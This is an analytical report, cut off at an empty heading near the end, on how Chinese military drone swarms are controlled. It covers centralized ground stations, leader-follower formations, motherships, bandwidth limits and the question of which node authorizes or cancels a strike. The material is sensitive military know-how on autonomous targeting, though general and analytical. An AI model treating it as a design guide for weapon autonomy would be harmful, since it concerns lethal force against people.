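# Centralized, leader-follower and distributed control of drone swarms in Chinese defense research

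## The control architectures and the steps of a strike decision

A drone swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and coordinate their actions on a shared mission. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are developing swarms for reconnaissance, deception and strike, and the universities and companies that design them have published extensively on how to control them. In some designs, one ground station gives every order. In others, most of the drones follow a leader, or the drones make decisions together by exchanging messages. The design affects who or what picks a target and gives the order to strike it, which many of the engineering papers don't discuss.

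Chinese work on military drones began in the early 1960s with radio-controlled targets and reconnaissance aircraft modeled on Soviet ones. Swarms came much later. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter 2025), a study for the American research organization CNA, dates their rapid development from 2021, when a new national Five-Year Plan called for "intelligentized" weapons, the PLA's word for weapons that rely on artificial intelligence. The Chinese writers it surveys admit that their country started late but believe it is catching up with the United States or passing it. They often write with a possible invasion or blockade of Taiwan in mind.

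### Nodes, links and what counts as a swarm

A large group of drones is not necessarily a swarm. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, the chip company Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show, all commanded by an external computer. *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats such displays as doubtful cases because drones that only fly pre-programmed paths do not collaborate. Some experts would accept two machines as a swarm, while others want at least forty. An essay on the American defense website War on the Rocks uses a stricter definition. It excludes both a group of drones flown by one operator and a group that follows a leader, because neither can adapt all at once when the situation changes. UNIDIR accepts a central controller that is itself a robot in the swarm, but notes that a group with a human in that role arguably falls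 outside the definition.

The strict test would exclude many of the Chinese designs, including those in which it is easiest to see who orders a strike. The broad sense of "swarm", which covers any group that exchanges information and coordinates on a shared mission, includes them.

A node is any point in the network that can send, receive or decide. It may be a drone, a crewed aircraft or a ground station, which is the vehicle, console or tablet people use to monitor and command the swarm. The communication graph is the map of which nodes can currently exchange messages. Mathematicians write it as G = (V, E), where V is the set of nodes and E is the set of pairs with a working link. A drone's neighbors are the nodes it shares a link with. Messages can hop from neighbor to neighbor, so two nodes out of direct range can still communicate if a chain of links joins them. The graph changes constantly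 as aircraft move, hills block signals or an enemy jams the radio. If no chain remains between two parts of the swarm, they can no longer exchange messages, and the swarm is said to be partitioned. The armed drones may then have lost contact with the only node that can approve an attack, even if every drone is still flying.

The graph is harder to manage in a larger swarm because n aircraft form n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 210 for 21 aircraft and 19,900 for 200. Designers therefore try to avoid making each drone track all the others. *Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that China's National University of Defense Technology had flown with 21 aircraft. The swarm divides itself into coordination groups based on the mission and on which aircraft can communicate, so the amount of information each aircraft needs about the others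 stays manageable as the swarm grows.

The literature uses "control" in several senses, which UNIDIR separates into command, control and coordination. Command concerns the orders that people give. Control, in the narrow sense, concerns the architecture that distributes tasks within the swarm, and coordination concerns how the machines carry out those tasks together. One swarm can mix methods across these categories, for instance sharing data by consensus while following a leader along a route. A paper on "distributed formation control" may therefore describe how aircraft keep their spacing without addressing who chooses targets.

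### Scharre's four models

The usual Western vocabulary for these arrangements comes from Paul Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, written when he was at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He set out four models, from the most centralized to the least:

- In centralized control, the drones send their information to one planner, which gives each drone its own task. The planner can reach a good plan quickly, but it needs a lot of bandwidth and the whole swarm depends on it.
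- In hierarchical control, "squad" controllers direct individual drones and higher controllers direct the squads. Local controllers can react faster than a distant center and are less exposed to a break in communications.
- In coordination by consensus, the drones exchange messages and converge on an answer by voting or by auction. This works over low-bandwidth links, though it may take several rounds of messages to reach a good answer.
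- In emergent coordination, each drone reacts to what it observes of the others or of its surroundings, as birds do in a flock. An enemy has no messages to jam, but a commander will find it harder to predict what the swarm does.

US analysts use this American scheme to try to judge which kind of control Chinese swarms use now, but Chinese engineers do not classify their own work this way. Liu and colleagues, for example, divide their system into five layers. One flies the aircraft, another handles vision and mission planning, a coordination layer lets the drones negotiate over tasks, and a communication layer carries the messages. A human interaction layer on the ground shows operators the situation and lets them command the swarm. The engineers call the system "fully distributed" because each aircraft runs its own cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, with no central controller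 for mission coordination.

Scharre's closest label for that would be coordination by consensus. The label fits the coordination layer reasonably well but not the human interaction layer, where commands still come from people at a ground station, so "fully distributed" does not mean that no one is in charge.

Other Western schemes classify swarm control differently. UNIDIR keeps the centralized and hierarchical models but adds "ensemble-level" control, in which a person broadcasts one command to the whole swarm, and "behavioural" control, in which the person picks from a library of pre-programmed behaviors. It treats leader-follower and consensus methods as forms of coordination that could, in theory, work within any of these architectures.

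Leader-follower control is not a separate category in Scharre's list of control models. The followers hold set positions relative to one or more leaders. A motion leader supplies only the path or position that the others follow, while a decision leader also assigns them tasks or targets. A swarm with one decision leader is close to Scharre's centralized model, and a swarm with several is close to his hierarchical model. Both Chinese and Western papers may use the word "leader" without specifying which kind they mean.

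Scharre expected real swarms to combine control models. A swarm might use a central planner while it has enough bandwidth and switch to decentralized decisions when it doesn't, or use different models for different kinds of decision. He thought people could also divide control, with one monitoring the health of the vehicles, another setting goals, and a third approving high-risk actions such as the use of force.

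### Five steps in a strike

Scharre's division of labor suggests analyzing any design by which node performs each step of a strike, whatever its engineers call the design. Targeting authority, the power to select a target and to order, withhold or cancel a strike on it, is rarely a single decision. A strike involves at least five steps, and an architecture can assign each to a different node.

| Step | The question | Where a design might place it |
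|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is something there, and where? | The sensors of any drone, or another aircraft |
| Identify | What is it, and is it a valid target? | Recognition software on the drone, or an operator watching the video |
| Assign | Which drone should attack it? | A planner at the ground station, a decision leader, or an auction among the drones |
| Authorize | May a weapon be used on it? | A commander on the ground or in a crewed aircraft; in principle, a leader drone or the attacking drone itself |
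| Cancel | Should an approved strike stop? | Any node that has the authority and can still reach the attacking drone |

In an example from UNIDIR, a human operator chooses the target and authorizes the swarm as a whole to attack it. The drones then decide among themselves which of them should carry out the attack, using factors such as distance and payload. Authorization is entirely central and assignment entirely decentralized, so calling the swarm "autonomous" or "human-controlled" is only half right unless the step is named. The American CODE program, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, gave the vehicles a slightly larger role. They recommend actions, and a human supervisor approves or rejects the recommendations or tells the group to collect more data.

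Liu and colleagues' system covers the early steps. Onboard software recognizes an object in the camera image, then estimates its position on the ground from its place in the image, the camera angle, and the aircraft's position and attitude. The coordination layer allocates tasks. In the field, the engineers demonstrated formation flight, target recognition and tracking. The missions ended at tracking, so they provide no evidence about authorization. The distributed architecture would accommodate an added weapon with or without a human approval step at the ground station.

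Assignment and authorization are easy to confuse, particularly in papers on "target assignment." The algorithms in these papers match drones to targets to maximize expected damage or minimize flight time, and they produce a list of drone-target pairs. The list by itself is a plan, but if the software sends it directly to the weapons without human approval, the assignment algorithm has in effect authorized the strikes. If a paper describes only how the list is produced, readers can't tell whether the system's designers intended a person to approve the strikes.

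The way targets are identified can also leave little to decide at the later authorization step. Live video lets an operator check the software's identification, but an operator who sees only an icon marked "radar vehicle" has to rely on it. Some of the identification may happen before takeoff. UNIDIR describes a plausible order for a swarm to go to an area, look for red things and form a boundary around them. Someone has to program what counts as a "red thing", and in an attack mission that person has partly selected the targets, perhaps days earlier and far from the battlefield.

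Authorization also varies in breadth, from one vehicle at one place to anything of a certain type inside an area for the next hour. The broader kind resembles the "box" that American planners had to draw for Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones, because the drones chose their own flight paths and nobody could file a flight plan for each. When a commander authorizes attacks throughout a box, the swarm picks the individual targets.

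Cancelling a strike places the heaviest demands on the network. A commander can authorize a strike before launch, but a cancellation responds to something new, such as a bus that has stopped beside the target, and has to reach the right drone between the approval and the impact. A swarm can therefore lose the ability to receive a cancellation while still carrying its authorization to strike, so any claim that people retain control of a swarm needs checking against this step in particular.

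### In, on and outside the loop

Chinese writers have their own three-level scale for the human role, which Chen and Stewart described in April 2025 for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center. With a human in the loop, a person controls the drone. With a human on the loop, the drone acts on its own while a person supervises and intervenes. With a human outside the loop, the person only sets the intention and the machines do the rest.

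At the middle level, a human must intervene for kinetic strikes, meaning attacks with physical weapons rather than jamming or deception. English-language writers often use "on the loop" more loosely, for a weapon that will attack unless its supervisor stops it. Under the Chinese definition, as Chen and Stewart report it, the supervisor's silence should not be enough to allow a strike. Of the five steps, detection, identification and assignment can all move to the swarm at this level, while authorization stays with a person. The definition of the outermost level does not reserve authorization for a human, though the original intention may set limits.

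The condition is somewhat ambiguous, because "intervene" could mean approving each attack separately or giving one approval for the whole swarm, as in UNIDIR's example. An operator with two hundred drones in the air would find these very different. The scale also does not identify an architecture, since a person can supervise, or only set the intention for, either a centralized swarm or one that works by consensus.

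A Chinese demonstration shows how hard it is to tell the levels apart from outside. In January 2026, state television showed a single soldier controlling more than 200 fixed-wing drones. According to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, each aircraft could switch between reconnaissance, decoy and strike roles by negotiating with the others, and the human's job had shifted from piloting aircraft to commanding effects. That description fits the middle level if the soldier must still approve each strike, but it fits the outermost level equally well. The negotiation over roles is part of the assignment step and does not show who authorizes a strike.

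### The main research bodies

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), in Changsha, is the PLA's engineering university and appears throughout this field. All nine researchers who wrote the 2019 swarm paper worked there. One of them, Xiang Xiaojia, also explained the 200-drone swarm's resistance to jamming in the January 2026 coverage. Because the groups behind the published architecture and the televised demonstration overlap, the paper is a reasonable guide to how the group thinks, but it does not prove that the later swarm runs on the same software.

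Beihang University in Beijing and Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an are civilian institutions with long-standing ties to the defense industry. Ditter recounts that Beihang, then called the Beijing Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, was developing uncrewed military aircraft in the 1960s. The Air Force Engineering University, also in Xi'an, belongs to the PLA Air Force. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics, has built and tested launchers for swarms of fixed-wing drones, so it is closer to usable equipment than most of the universities.

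Institutions beyond these five also work on swarms. Ditter cites a 2022 article in a Chinese ordnance journal that lists the Academy of Military Science, the National Defense University, the Air Force Engineering University, and aviation and shipbuilding institutes among the organizations in the field. Ditter thinks dozens of industry institutes are probably involved. The National Defense University, which teaches strategy to senior officers, is separate from NUDT, despite their similar English names.

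### How much weight the Chinese sources bear

Authoritative Chinese military texts such as the *Science of Military Strategy* do not discuss how autonomous a swarm should be or who should command it. China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* describes the book as a core textbook for senior PLA officers. The National Defense University revised it in August 2020, adding material on "intelligentization." Evidence about targeting authority in swarms therefore has to come from less authoritative sources.

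Mattis (2015), in *Observations on PLA Studies*, recommends a method that CNA analysts developed for ranking PLA publications. The most authoritative books tend to have principal editors and an editorial committee instead of individually named authors, and the relevant PLA departments will have coordinated on the text. Articles about tactics rank well below them. Apart from factual news reports, Mattis argues, most of these articles give their authors' opinions and do not state what the PLA intends. This applies even to the PLA's own newspaper, *PLA Daily*. Kevin McCauley, a former US intelligence officer, analyzed its March 17, 2026 article on "winning by quantity" in swarm operations, which is a contribution to a debate rather than an order to the force.

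Mattis adds that PLA publications often do not distinguish what the military has from what it wants, and that some Chinese writing is meant to deter foreigners or motivate people at home. According to Ditter's survey, PLA researchers also study American drone programs closely, so a passage about swarm control in a Chinese journal may describe an American system or respond to one.

Technical papers and patents rank lowest in authority because the people who write them, such as engineers at Beihang, do not set rules for the use of force. They are still the best available sources on how a design works, because they specify which node computes what and which messages it needs. A patent shows only that someone thought an arrangement worth protecting, and the applicant may not have built it. A paper with flight tests is stronger evidence, but only for what the tests covered.

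State television, by contrast, is good evidence that a number of drones took off together but poor evidence of how they made decisions, since a formation following a central computer's instructions can look the same on film as one that coordinates itself. UNIDIR quotes Scharre as saying of large swarms, "What matters are the things you can't see." The claims also lose detail as news outlets repeat them. DroneXL took its account of the 200-drone test from the Indian broadcaster NDTV, which drew on the *South China Morning Post*'s report on the Chinese broadcast.

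These sources are hardest to interpret when they don't mention weapon release. The engineers may have assumed that a commander would approve every strike, left the subject to another department, or been forbidden by their employer to publish it. The design can still rule out some possibilities. If the drones can't choose a target without data from the ground station, every target choice depends partly on that station, even if the paper doesn't say so. If the drones can carry out every step on board, the design permits a strike without a human but doesn't show whether the PLA would carry one out.

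## Swarms directed from a ground station

Under centralized control, a single planner directs every drone. This planner can be a leader drone or a ground station, as *Sustainable Air-Ground Integrated Coverage Networks* (2026) notes. If it is on the ground, the people authorized to order a strike can sit next to the computer that plans it. Since at least 2020, the PLA has discussed how AI could let a single command node coordinate dozens of drones at once, according to *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a report from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington.

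### The control loop

The control loop starts with each drone sending the ground station its position, altitude, condition and sensor data. The station then fuses these reports into one picture. If two drones report a vehicle at positions 40 meters apart, the software has to determine whether they saw one vehicle or two. The commander's map shows the result, so a fusion error can hide a real vehicle or add one that doesn't exist.

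The station then assigns targets to the drones. A typical planner scores every drone-target pair, for example by the distance the drone would have to fly, and searches for the set of pairs with the lowest total. Suppose drone A is 4 km from a radar and 5 km from a missile launcher, while drone B is 5 km from the radar and 12 km from the launcher. If A takes the nearer target, B has to fly 12 km to the other one, and the total is 16 km. Neither drone could find the better assignment from its own distances alone, but a planner with all four distances sends A to the launcher and B to the radar, for a total of 10 km.

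The station then sends the drones their orders, either in real time or as instructions loaded in advance. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025), a survey of drone research, lists central computation and real-time optimization as the main advantages of this arrangement. The drones also don't need a network among themselves, because all communication passes through the station, but they have to stay within its radio range.

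Liu and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology propose that a station send commands one at a time, waiting for the swarm to acknowledge each before sending the next. If an acknowledgment doesn't arrive, the station can't tell whether the order or the reply was lost. This hardly matters for a search order, because the station can send it again. After an order to cancel a strike, however, the commander may not find out in time whether the drone received it.

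*Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) describes Crazyswarm, a laboratory system controlled almost entirely from the ground. A single computer coordinates up to 49 very small quadcopters. It plans all the paths, prevents collisions and broadcasts the next setpoint to each aircraft, whose own processor only has to control its attitude. An external motion-capture system supplies the positions. A drone built this way has no means of choosing a target. Military drones carry their own navigation equipment and often their own recognition software, so a centrally controlled military swarm can usually do more on board than the control scheme uses.

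### Where the five steps fall

Of the five steps in a strike, only detection has to happen in the air. Identification can happen at the station, where an operator or software examines the video. The planner handles assignment. Authorization comes after the plan is finished and before the station transmits the orders. The station sends any cancellation over the same link.

Directing a swarm from a ground station makes targeting authority easier to locate than it is in other designs. Every strike order comes from the station, so an investigator would know which computer's records to examine and which crew to question. Switching the station off is also a simple test of where that authority lies, because no drone then receives a new target, though drones may still carry out orders they already have.

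Locating strike authority at the ground station does not always show who exercises it. If the station's software passes its target list straight to the drones, no one there makes the decision. The decision may also come from outside the station. According to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026), an October 2026 commentary in *PLA Daily* complained that troops in recent conflicts had to seek approval "level by level" before striking. PLA commanders also share responsibility for their units with a political commissar, and the unit's Communist Party committee supervises the most important decisions. The operator at the console may therefore only be passing on an authorization from several levels up.

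### How many drones the radio can carry

Controlling a swarm from one ground station also sends all its traffic there, which quickly becomes a problem. If each drone sent a 100-byte status message twice a second, for example, it would transmit 100 × 8 × 2 = 1,600 bits per second, or 1.6 kilobits, at 8 bits per byte. Liu and colleagues put the capacity of long-range radio systems, which reach more than 10 km, on the order of 100 kilobits per second.

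| Drones | Status traffic (kilobits per second) | Share of a 100-kilobit channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | under 2% |
| 21 | about 34 | about a third |
| 62 | about 99 | practically all |
| 200 | 320 | more than three times the capacity |

The channel could comfortably carry the traffic from the 21 aircraft that the university flew, but 62 would fill it even without any orders from the station. These figures assume one shared channel and leave out the extra bits that any radio protocol adds. A better radio or a second channel would raise the limit, but traffic would still grow with every drone.

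If designers make the drones report less often, sending one message every four seconds, 200 drones need only 40 kilobits per second. But the university's fixed-wing aircraft cruise at 19 meters per second, so each would fly 76 meters between reports. A commander can supervise a swarm on information that old, but a central computer couldn't safely use it to keep closely spaced aircraft apart, so the drones would have to handle collision avoidance on board.

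A single compressed video feed might take 1 megabit per second, which would fill ten of these channels. Wi-Fi-type networks offer more capacity, but Liu and colleagues found that most published systems using them had a range of only about 300 meters. Their own design shortens the position and command messages and puts images and video on a separate channel for data that can tolerate delay.

The video limit affects who identifies targets. If the station can't receive every feed, the obvious solution is for each drone to analyze its own images and send down only those that may show a target. This moves part of the identification onto the drones. The operator can still reject a proposed target, but can't notice one that the software missed.

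### Two Chinese cases of off-board decision

The clearest Chinese example is an exercise in December 2023. GJ-2 drones sent target data to a base control tower, and controllers there ordered J-16 fighter jets to strike.

The account describes drones reporting to a tower but no coordination among the drones, so this was not a full swarm. Crewed J-16s made the attack, and a pilot who sees something wrong can hold fire even if the tower does not cancel the attack. If armed drones replaced the J-16s, that safeguard would disappear unless the designers built something similar into the software.

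Chinese media had shown the same two types of aircraft together earlier that year, and the events are easy to confuse. In August 2023 the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that one GJ-2 and two J-16s had trained together, but did not say when. The same month, according to the defense publisher Janes, state television showed operators flying GJ-2s at long range from a mobile ground station that filled three vehicles and used a satellite antenna.

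A third item from that August, a video posted by a pro-PLA YouTube channel, includes the spoken exchanges in a drone-directed strike. The Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI) translated it as *Footage Of Chinese PLA Drill In Which Drone Is Used To Call*. One speaker reports a suspected target and requests identification. Another tells the drone unit to keep monitoring and has a separate unit investigate. A commander confirms the position and orders the J-16s to strike only after a soldier reports a high-value target and asks for air support. When someone sights "enemy" reinforcements, he has to request a supplementary strike, so the first authorization evidently didn't cover new targets. The video is an edited record of a drill and shows how its makers wanted the procedure to look. But it shows different people handling detection, identification and authorization, which few of the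 technical papers do.

The other off-board case is a simulator from the 28th Research Institute of CETC, the state-owned electronics company. It involved a pair of aircraft, again well short of a swarm. It appeared to compute options away from the aircraft and send them to the pilot and the wingman, though the evidence doesn't confirm this. This would divide the decision differently from the December exercise, because a distant computer generates the options and the pilot may choose among them. If the options include targets, the computer has already narrowed the selection before the pilot sees it. It would then matter a great deal whether the wingman waits for the pilot's choice or acts on an option as soon as it arrives, but this is unclear from the available description.

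### Overload, delay and the exposed center

Chinese writers object that a commander directing many drones at once will be overloaded, risking "chaos." An operator who had to deal with each aircraft separately would need almost 17 minutes to give every drone in a swarm of 200 just five seconds of attention. The university's aircraft have a nominal endurance of one hour, so each would get attention three or four times in a flight. Liu and colleagues similarly concluded from their own field experiments that ordinary ground-control software is unsuitable for swarms because it has people supervise the flight control of individual aircraft.

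The engineers propose using higher-level commands. The operator tells the swarm to search for targets, track them or form up, and the station analyzes incoming data and highlights the important results before the operator sees them. This would reduce the operator's workload, but it also gives up some centralization, because a drone that has only been told to search must work out the details itself or with its neighbors. The engineers acknowledge that high-level commands depend heavily on the swarm's autonomy. The January 2026 broadcast of one soldier controlling more than 200 drones is weak evidence that strict central control can work at that scale, because those drones were negotiating their roles among themselves.

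Another option is to add computing power on the ground. Liu and colleagues suggest connecting the ground station to servers or even a data center, since it has better access to electricity and high-bandwidth networks than a small aircraft does. They expect this to allow tasks such as building three-dimensional models to run in real time. The extra servers would speed up data fusion and planning, but they wouldn't help when the radio channel delays the data.

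Some of the delay comes from waiting for human approval, which faster machines won't remove. In the October *PLA Daily* commentary, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin blamed the approval chain for missed opportunities. They wanted a frontline unit's authority to widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterward, with strategic and campaign-level operations staying under centralized command. In November, two Air Force researchers described how Ukrainian troops using the Delta battlefield system can strike without asking again if the target is inside their assigned area and they already hold delegated authority. The PLA could adopt either idea without changing a centralized swarm, because the ground station would still send every order, but its crew would no longer need permission for each one. DroneXL presents all of this as newspaper debate, not a change in the rules.

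The most serious weakness is that the ground station is a single point of failure. Shi and Zhao note that an enemy can readily locate a large, stationary headquarters and strike it with long-range precision weapons. A mobile station is harder to find, but it still has to communicate with the swarm. In *Designing for Doctrine*, US Air Force captain Enloe compares centrally directed swarms to drone light shows. He argues that such a swarm needs a constant supply of specific orders and is likely to fail when communications degrade. Chinese industry seems to share the concern. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, reports that in September 2026 CETC credited "decentralized networking" with helping swarms recover from losses and jamming. However, the Atlas swarm system that state television demonstrated in March includes a command vehicle.

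Some research supports centralized control. In *Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs* (2024), robots had to cover an area together, and the more centralized approaches performed better, including in tests of scalability and fault tolerance. But the researchers didn't test communication bottlenecks or the failure of a supervising robot, which an enemy would try to cause. They warn that the advantage could be hard to maintain under such conditions.

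*Centralized Control Architecture for Human-Supervised Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* favors centralized control on every measure it considers, including fault tolerance and the predictability of decisions, provided that the swarm has redundant command nodes and a mesh network. It also argues that decentralized designs are fundamentally weak on human oversight. This argument is convincing because a supervisor of a centralized swarm has one plan to inspect instead of many local decisions. The claim about fault tolerance depends on the backup nodes, which require the network to have a reliable way of determining which station is in charge. Otherwise, a drone could receive an order to attack from one station and an order to cancel from another.

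### Approving a plan made by a machine

Clearer oversight matters less if the supervisor only approves what the station proposes. Suppose the station's planner proposes twenty drone-target pairs and the commander approves the list. The commander has authorized twenty strikes, but whether they also selected the targets depends on the station's controls. They are still selecting if they can inspect each target, remove or add targets, and have the planner recompute the rest. If they can only accept or reject the whole list, they have a veto, and a one-minute deadline would leave three seconds per target.

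*PLA Daily* has endorsed a model in which humans plan and AI executes, according to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025). A station that generates its own target list reverses this order, at least for individual strikes, because the machine plans and the human approves. The commander arguably still plans at a higher level by choosing the mission, the area and the kinds of target, but the software picks the specific targets.

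Whoever decides what the planner should minimize also makes part of the selection. In the earlier example, if only drone A were available, a planner that minimizes distance would send it to the radar at 4 km instead of the launcher at 5 km, even though the launcher might be much more dangerous. The engineer who chose distance, perhaps months before, would in effect have picked the radar without knowing that either target existed. The commander could correct the choice, but only if the screen showed the rejected option and the reason for rejecting it. For this reason, the paper in favor of centralized control calls for highly autonomous systems to show operators their reasoning and a measure of confidence.

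Liu and colleagues give examples of commands for the operator's main panel, but none is an attack command. Their paper therefore does not show whether a PLA operator could edit a target list or only accept it.

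## Leader-follower formations and motherships

A ground station can direct one aircraft and have the others follow it, so it doesn't have to send every drone its own flight path. In most formation papers, the leader only gives the others something to follow. In other Chinese work, the leader also assigns tasks to the smaller drones. This leader may be a crewed fighter, a helicopter or a large uncrewed mothership, so there may or may not be a person on board when it assigns a target.

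### The follower's calculation

A follower keeps its place by comparing where it is with where it should be. Let p_L be the leader's position, p_i the position of follower number i, and d_i that follower's offset, a fixed distance and direction from the leader. The follower's desired position is p_L + d_i, and its error is the gap between its actual and desired positions:

e_i = p_i − p_L − d_i

*Distributed Leader-Follower Formation Tracking Control of Multiple Quad-rotors* (2020) uses this expression and defines the controller's job as driving the error to zero over time. A simple controller that does so has the follower fly at the velocity

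v_i = v_L − k·e_i

where v_L is the leader's velocity and k, the gain, is a positive number that sets how hard the follower corrects.

Suppose the leader is at (1000, 500), meaning 1,000 meters east and 500 meters north of a reference point, and flies east at 19 meters per second. A follower with the offset (−50, −30) should be 50 meters behind the leader and 30 meters to its right, at (950, 470). It is actually at (930, 480), so its error is (−20, 10), or 20 meters too far back and 10 meters too far left. With k = 0.2 per second, the correction is (4, −2), and the follower flies at (23, −2), slightly faster than the leader and drifting right. Its distance from the correct position falls from about 22 meters to 8 meters after five seconds and 3 meters after ten.

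The follower needs the leader's velocity as well as its position. Without v_L in the formula, this follower would settle 95 meters behind its place, because only an error that large would make it fly at 19 meters per second. Similarly, if the leader's position report is one second old, the follower aims for a point 19 meters too far back.

Some designs also rotate the offset as the leader turns. *Radial Basis Function Neural Networks for Formation Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) multiplies the offset by a rotation based on the leader's heading, so a drone behind the leader stays behind it. In the example, a left turn to the north would change the offset from (−50, −30) to (30, −50). If the offset stayed fixed on the map, the same drone would end up on the leader's left.

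Fixed-wing aircraft can't always obey such a controller. A follower 60 meters ahead of its place would have to slow from 19 to 7 meters per second, which may be too slow to stay in the air. Chen, Cong and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology addressed this problem in *Coordinated Path Following Control of Fixed-wing Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2019). They point out that an aircraft's minimum speed and maximum turn rate set its tightest turn, and that drones can drop out of a formation if the control law ignores these limits. None of this mathematics involves weapons or targets.

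### Several leaders, chains and virtual leaders

The basic arrangement has one leader. Ma, Ji and Fang (2025), in *A Multi-UAV Formation Obstacle Avoidance Method Combined Improved Simulated Annealing and Adaptive*, simulated a triangle of one leader and four followers. The leader heads for a fixed point, and its route sets the formation's path. The software treats the destination as attracting the drones and obstacles as repelling them. Each follower is drawn toward its own place in the formation and also corrects its spacing from the neighbors it can communicate with. The researchers call this "distributed" because each drone works out its own movements, although four of the five drones follow the leader.

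A formation with several leaders can also change shape. *Hierarchical control method for affine formation of fixed-wing UAV swarm* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies affine formation control to fixed-wing drones. In this method, each follower's place is a weighted average of the leaders' positions, so the formation can stretch, turn or skew as the leaders move. For example, a follower weighted equally between leaders at (100, 0) and (0, 100) belongs at (50, 50). If the second leader moves to (0, 200), the follower's place shifts to (50, 100) without anyone sending it a new offset. Three leaders that are not in a straight line are enough to fix every follower's place on a flat map.

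A drone can also follow another follower, which produces a chain or, if several drones follow each one, a tree. The drones in Chen and colleagues' design form a chain. They all have the same path, and each one monitors only the distance along it to the drone directly ahead. If that distance should be 100 meters but is 130, the drone behind has to catch up. The engineers tested this in computer simulations, some with real autopilots connected. The university's 21-aircraft swarm used this type of control for its leaders.

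Chains need few links, but the delays at each link add up. If each of five links adds 0.2 seconds, the last drone works with information that is one second old. *Distributed Leader-Follower Formation Tracking Control of Multiple Quad-rotors* addresses a related problem by giving each drone an "observer", software that estimates the leader's path from what its neighbors report. This works for a path because the next message improves a flawed estimate. A drone can't estimate a cancellation this way, so another drone has to pass on the actual order.

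The leader can be virtual, a moving point that the drones' computers use as a common reference. In *Coordinated trajectory tracking of multiple vertical take-off and landing UAVs* (2017), only some of the followers receive the virtual leader's movements, and the rest rely on their neighbors. Zhang and Liu (2019), in *Robust Cooperative Formation Control of Fixed-Wing Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, used virtual leaders in simulations of five aircraft flying close together to save energy. An enemy can't shoot down a virtual leader but can still jam the messages that describe its path. An operator transmitting the path live, or a planner loading it before takeoff, decides where the formation goes.

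### Motion leaders and decision leaders

One way to tell what kind of leader a paper describes is to imagine replacing the leader with a recording of its flight path. The followers of a motion leader would behave exactly as before, but those of a decision leader would be left without tasks or targets. The messages also distinguish the two, since both kinds of leader send their position and velocity, but only a decision leader sends instructions to particular drones, such as telling drone 7 to track vehicle 3.

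Ma and colleagues' leader is a motion leader. Their paper repeatedly uses "target" for the point the leader is flying toward and calls each follower's place in the formation its "virtual target", so someone searching by keyword could easily mistake it for a paper about attacks. The leaders in affine formation control are also motion leaders in terms of geometry, since followers need only the leaders' positions. "Hierarchical" in the title of Ao and colleagues' paper describes a control method, not a chain of command.

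Liu and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology separate formation planning from task allocation especially clearly. In their swarm, a formation planner generates the leaders' paths and the followers' relative positions. A separate task allocator selects the leaders and, in a tracking mission, assigns a target to each drone, possibly through a market-like negotiation. A leader therefore does not assign targets to the other drones. Mission commands come from the ground station, and software on each aircraft passes them to the right module. The leader's control over movement is also limited, because collision avoidance takes priority over the mission.

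The same caution applies to designs based on animals. *无人机仿鸟群协同控制发展现状及关键技术* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a review of drone control modeled on bird flocks, lists hierarchical control as a key technology, alongside control of how the drones interact and behave. A bird at the front of a flock may determine when the others turn, but it doesn't give them separate jobs, so engineers who copy only that behavior will get a leader that directs only the other drones' motion.

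Decision leaders appear mainly in research on crewed aircraft working with drones. *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative combat system* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an Air Force-linked review of this field, treats "command decision" and "formation control" as separate technologies. It cites a 2021 paper on using a leader-follower method to keep crewed and uncrewed aircraft in formation, and a 2016 paper on allocating decisions between a crewed aircraft and combat drones. The same fighter could therefore be a motion leader in one paper and a decision leader in another.

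A motion leader can still influence which targets a swarm attacks. If each drone has permission to strike any radar it finds within 2 kilometers of its route, a leader that turns north exposes the radars there to attack instead of those to the south. The leader has assigned no targets, and its message log would contain only positions and speeds. An investigator would also have to find out who set the route and who approved the broad permission to strike.

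### Mothership warfare

Chinese military writing uses the term 舰群战 for formations whose leader is much more powerful than its followers. The term literally means "ship-group warfare" but is usually translated as "mothership warfare". A larger platform processes data and makes decisions for the small drones around it, which act mainly as its sensors and weapons.

Weight is one reason to do this. The control box in Liu and colleagues' swarm weighs 450 grams, on a fixed-wing aircraft with a maximum takeoff weight of 4.6 kilograms. A bigger computer would leave less capacity for the battery, the camera or a warhead. Zhang and colleagues also list drones' limited computing power and intelligence as weaknesses of distributed task assignment. They credit centralized optimization with better overall solutions, but warn that large, complex and fast-changing battles are hard to represent with it. A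 mothership has room for a better computer, but that doesn't remove the difficulty of representing such battles.

In a strike, the mothership would run much the same cycle as a centralized ground station, from combining the drones' reports to assigning targets, but the people involved may be in very different places. A crewed mothership can have an officer next to the planning computer. An uncrewed one can send its proposed target list to a distant commander and wait for approval, or it can transmit the orders without waiting for approval. Moving "decisions" to the mothership could describe any of these arrangements, so the word alone doesn't show who authorizes a strike.

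Reports about motherships usually focus on what they can carry. *China's New Aerial Mothership Drone Will Launch 100 Drones* (Osborn, 2025) relays news reports that the uncrewed Jiu Tian made its first flight in northwest China and can release 100 small drones. That would make it a mothership in the sense of a carrier. If it releases the drones and flies home, it has no authority over their targets. The same applies to the truck and helicopter that launched drones in a 2020 test Ditter describes. To show that a carrier is also a decision leader, a source would have to describe the orders it sends after launch.

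### The crewed lead aircraft

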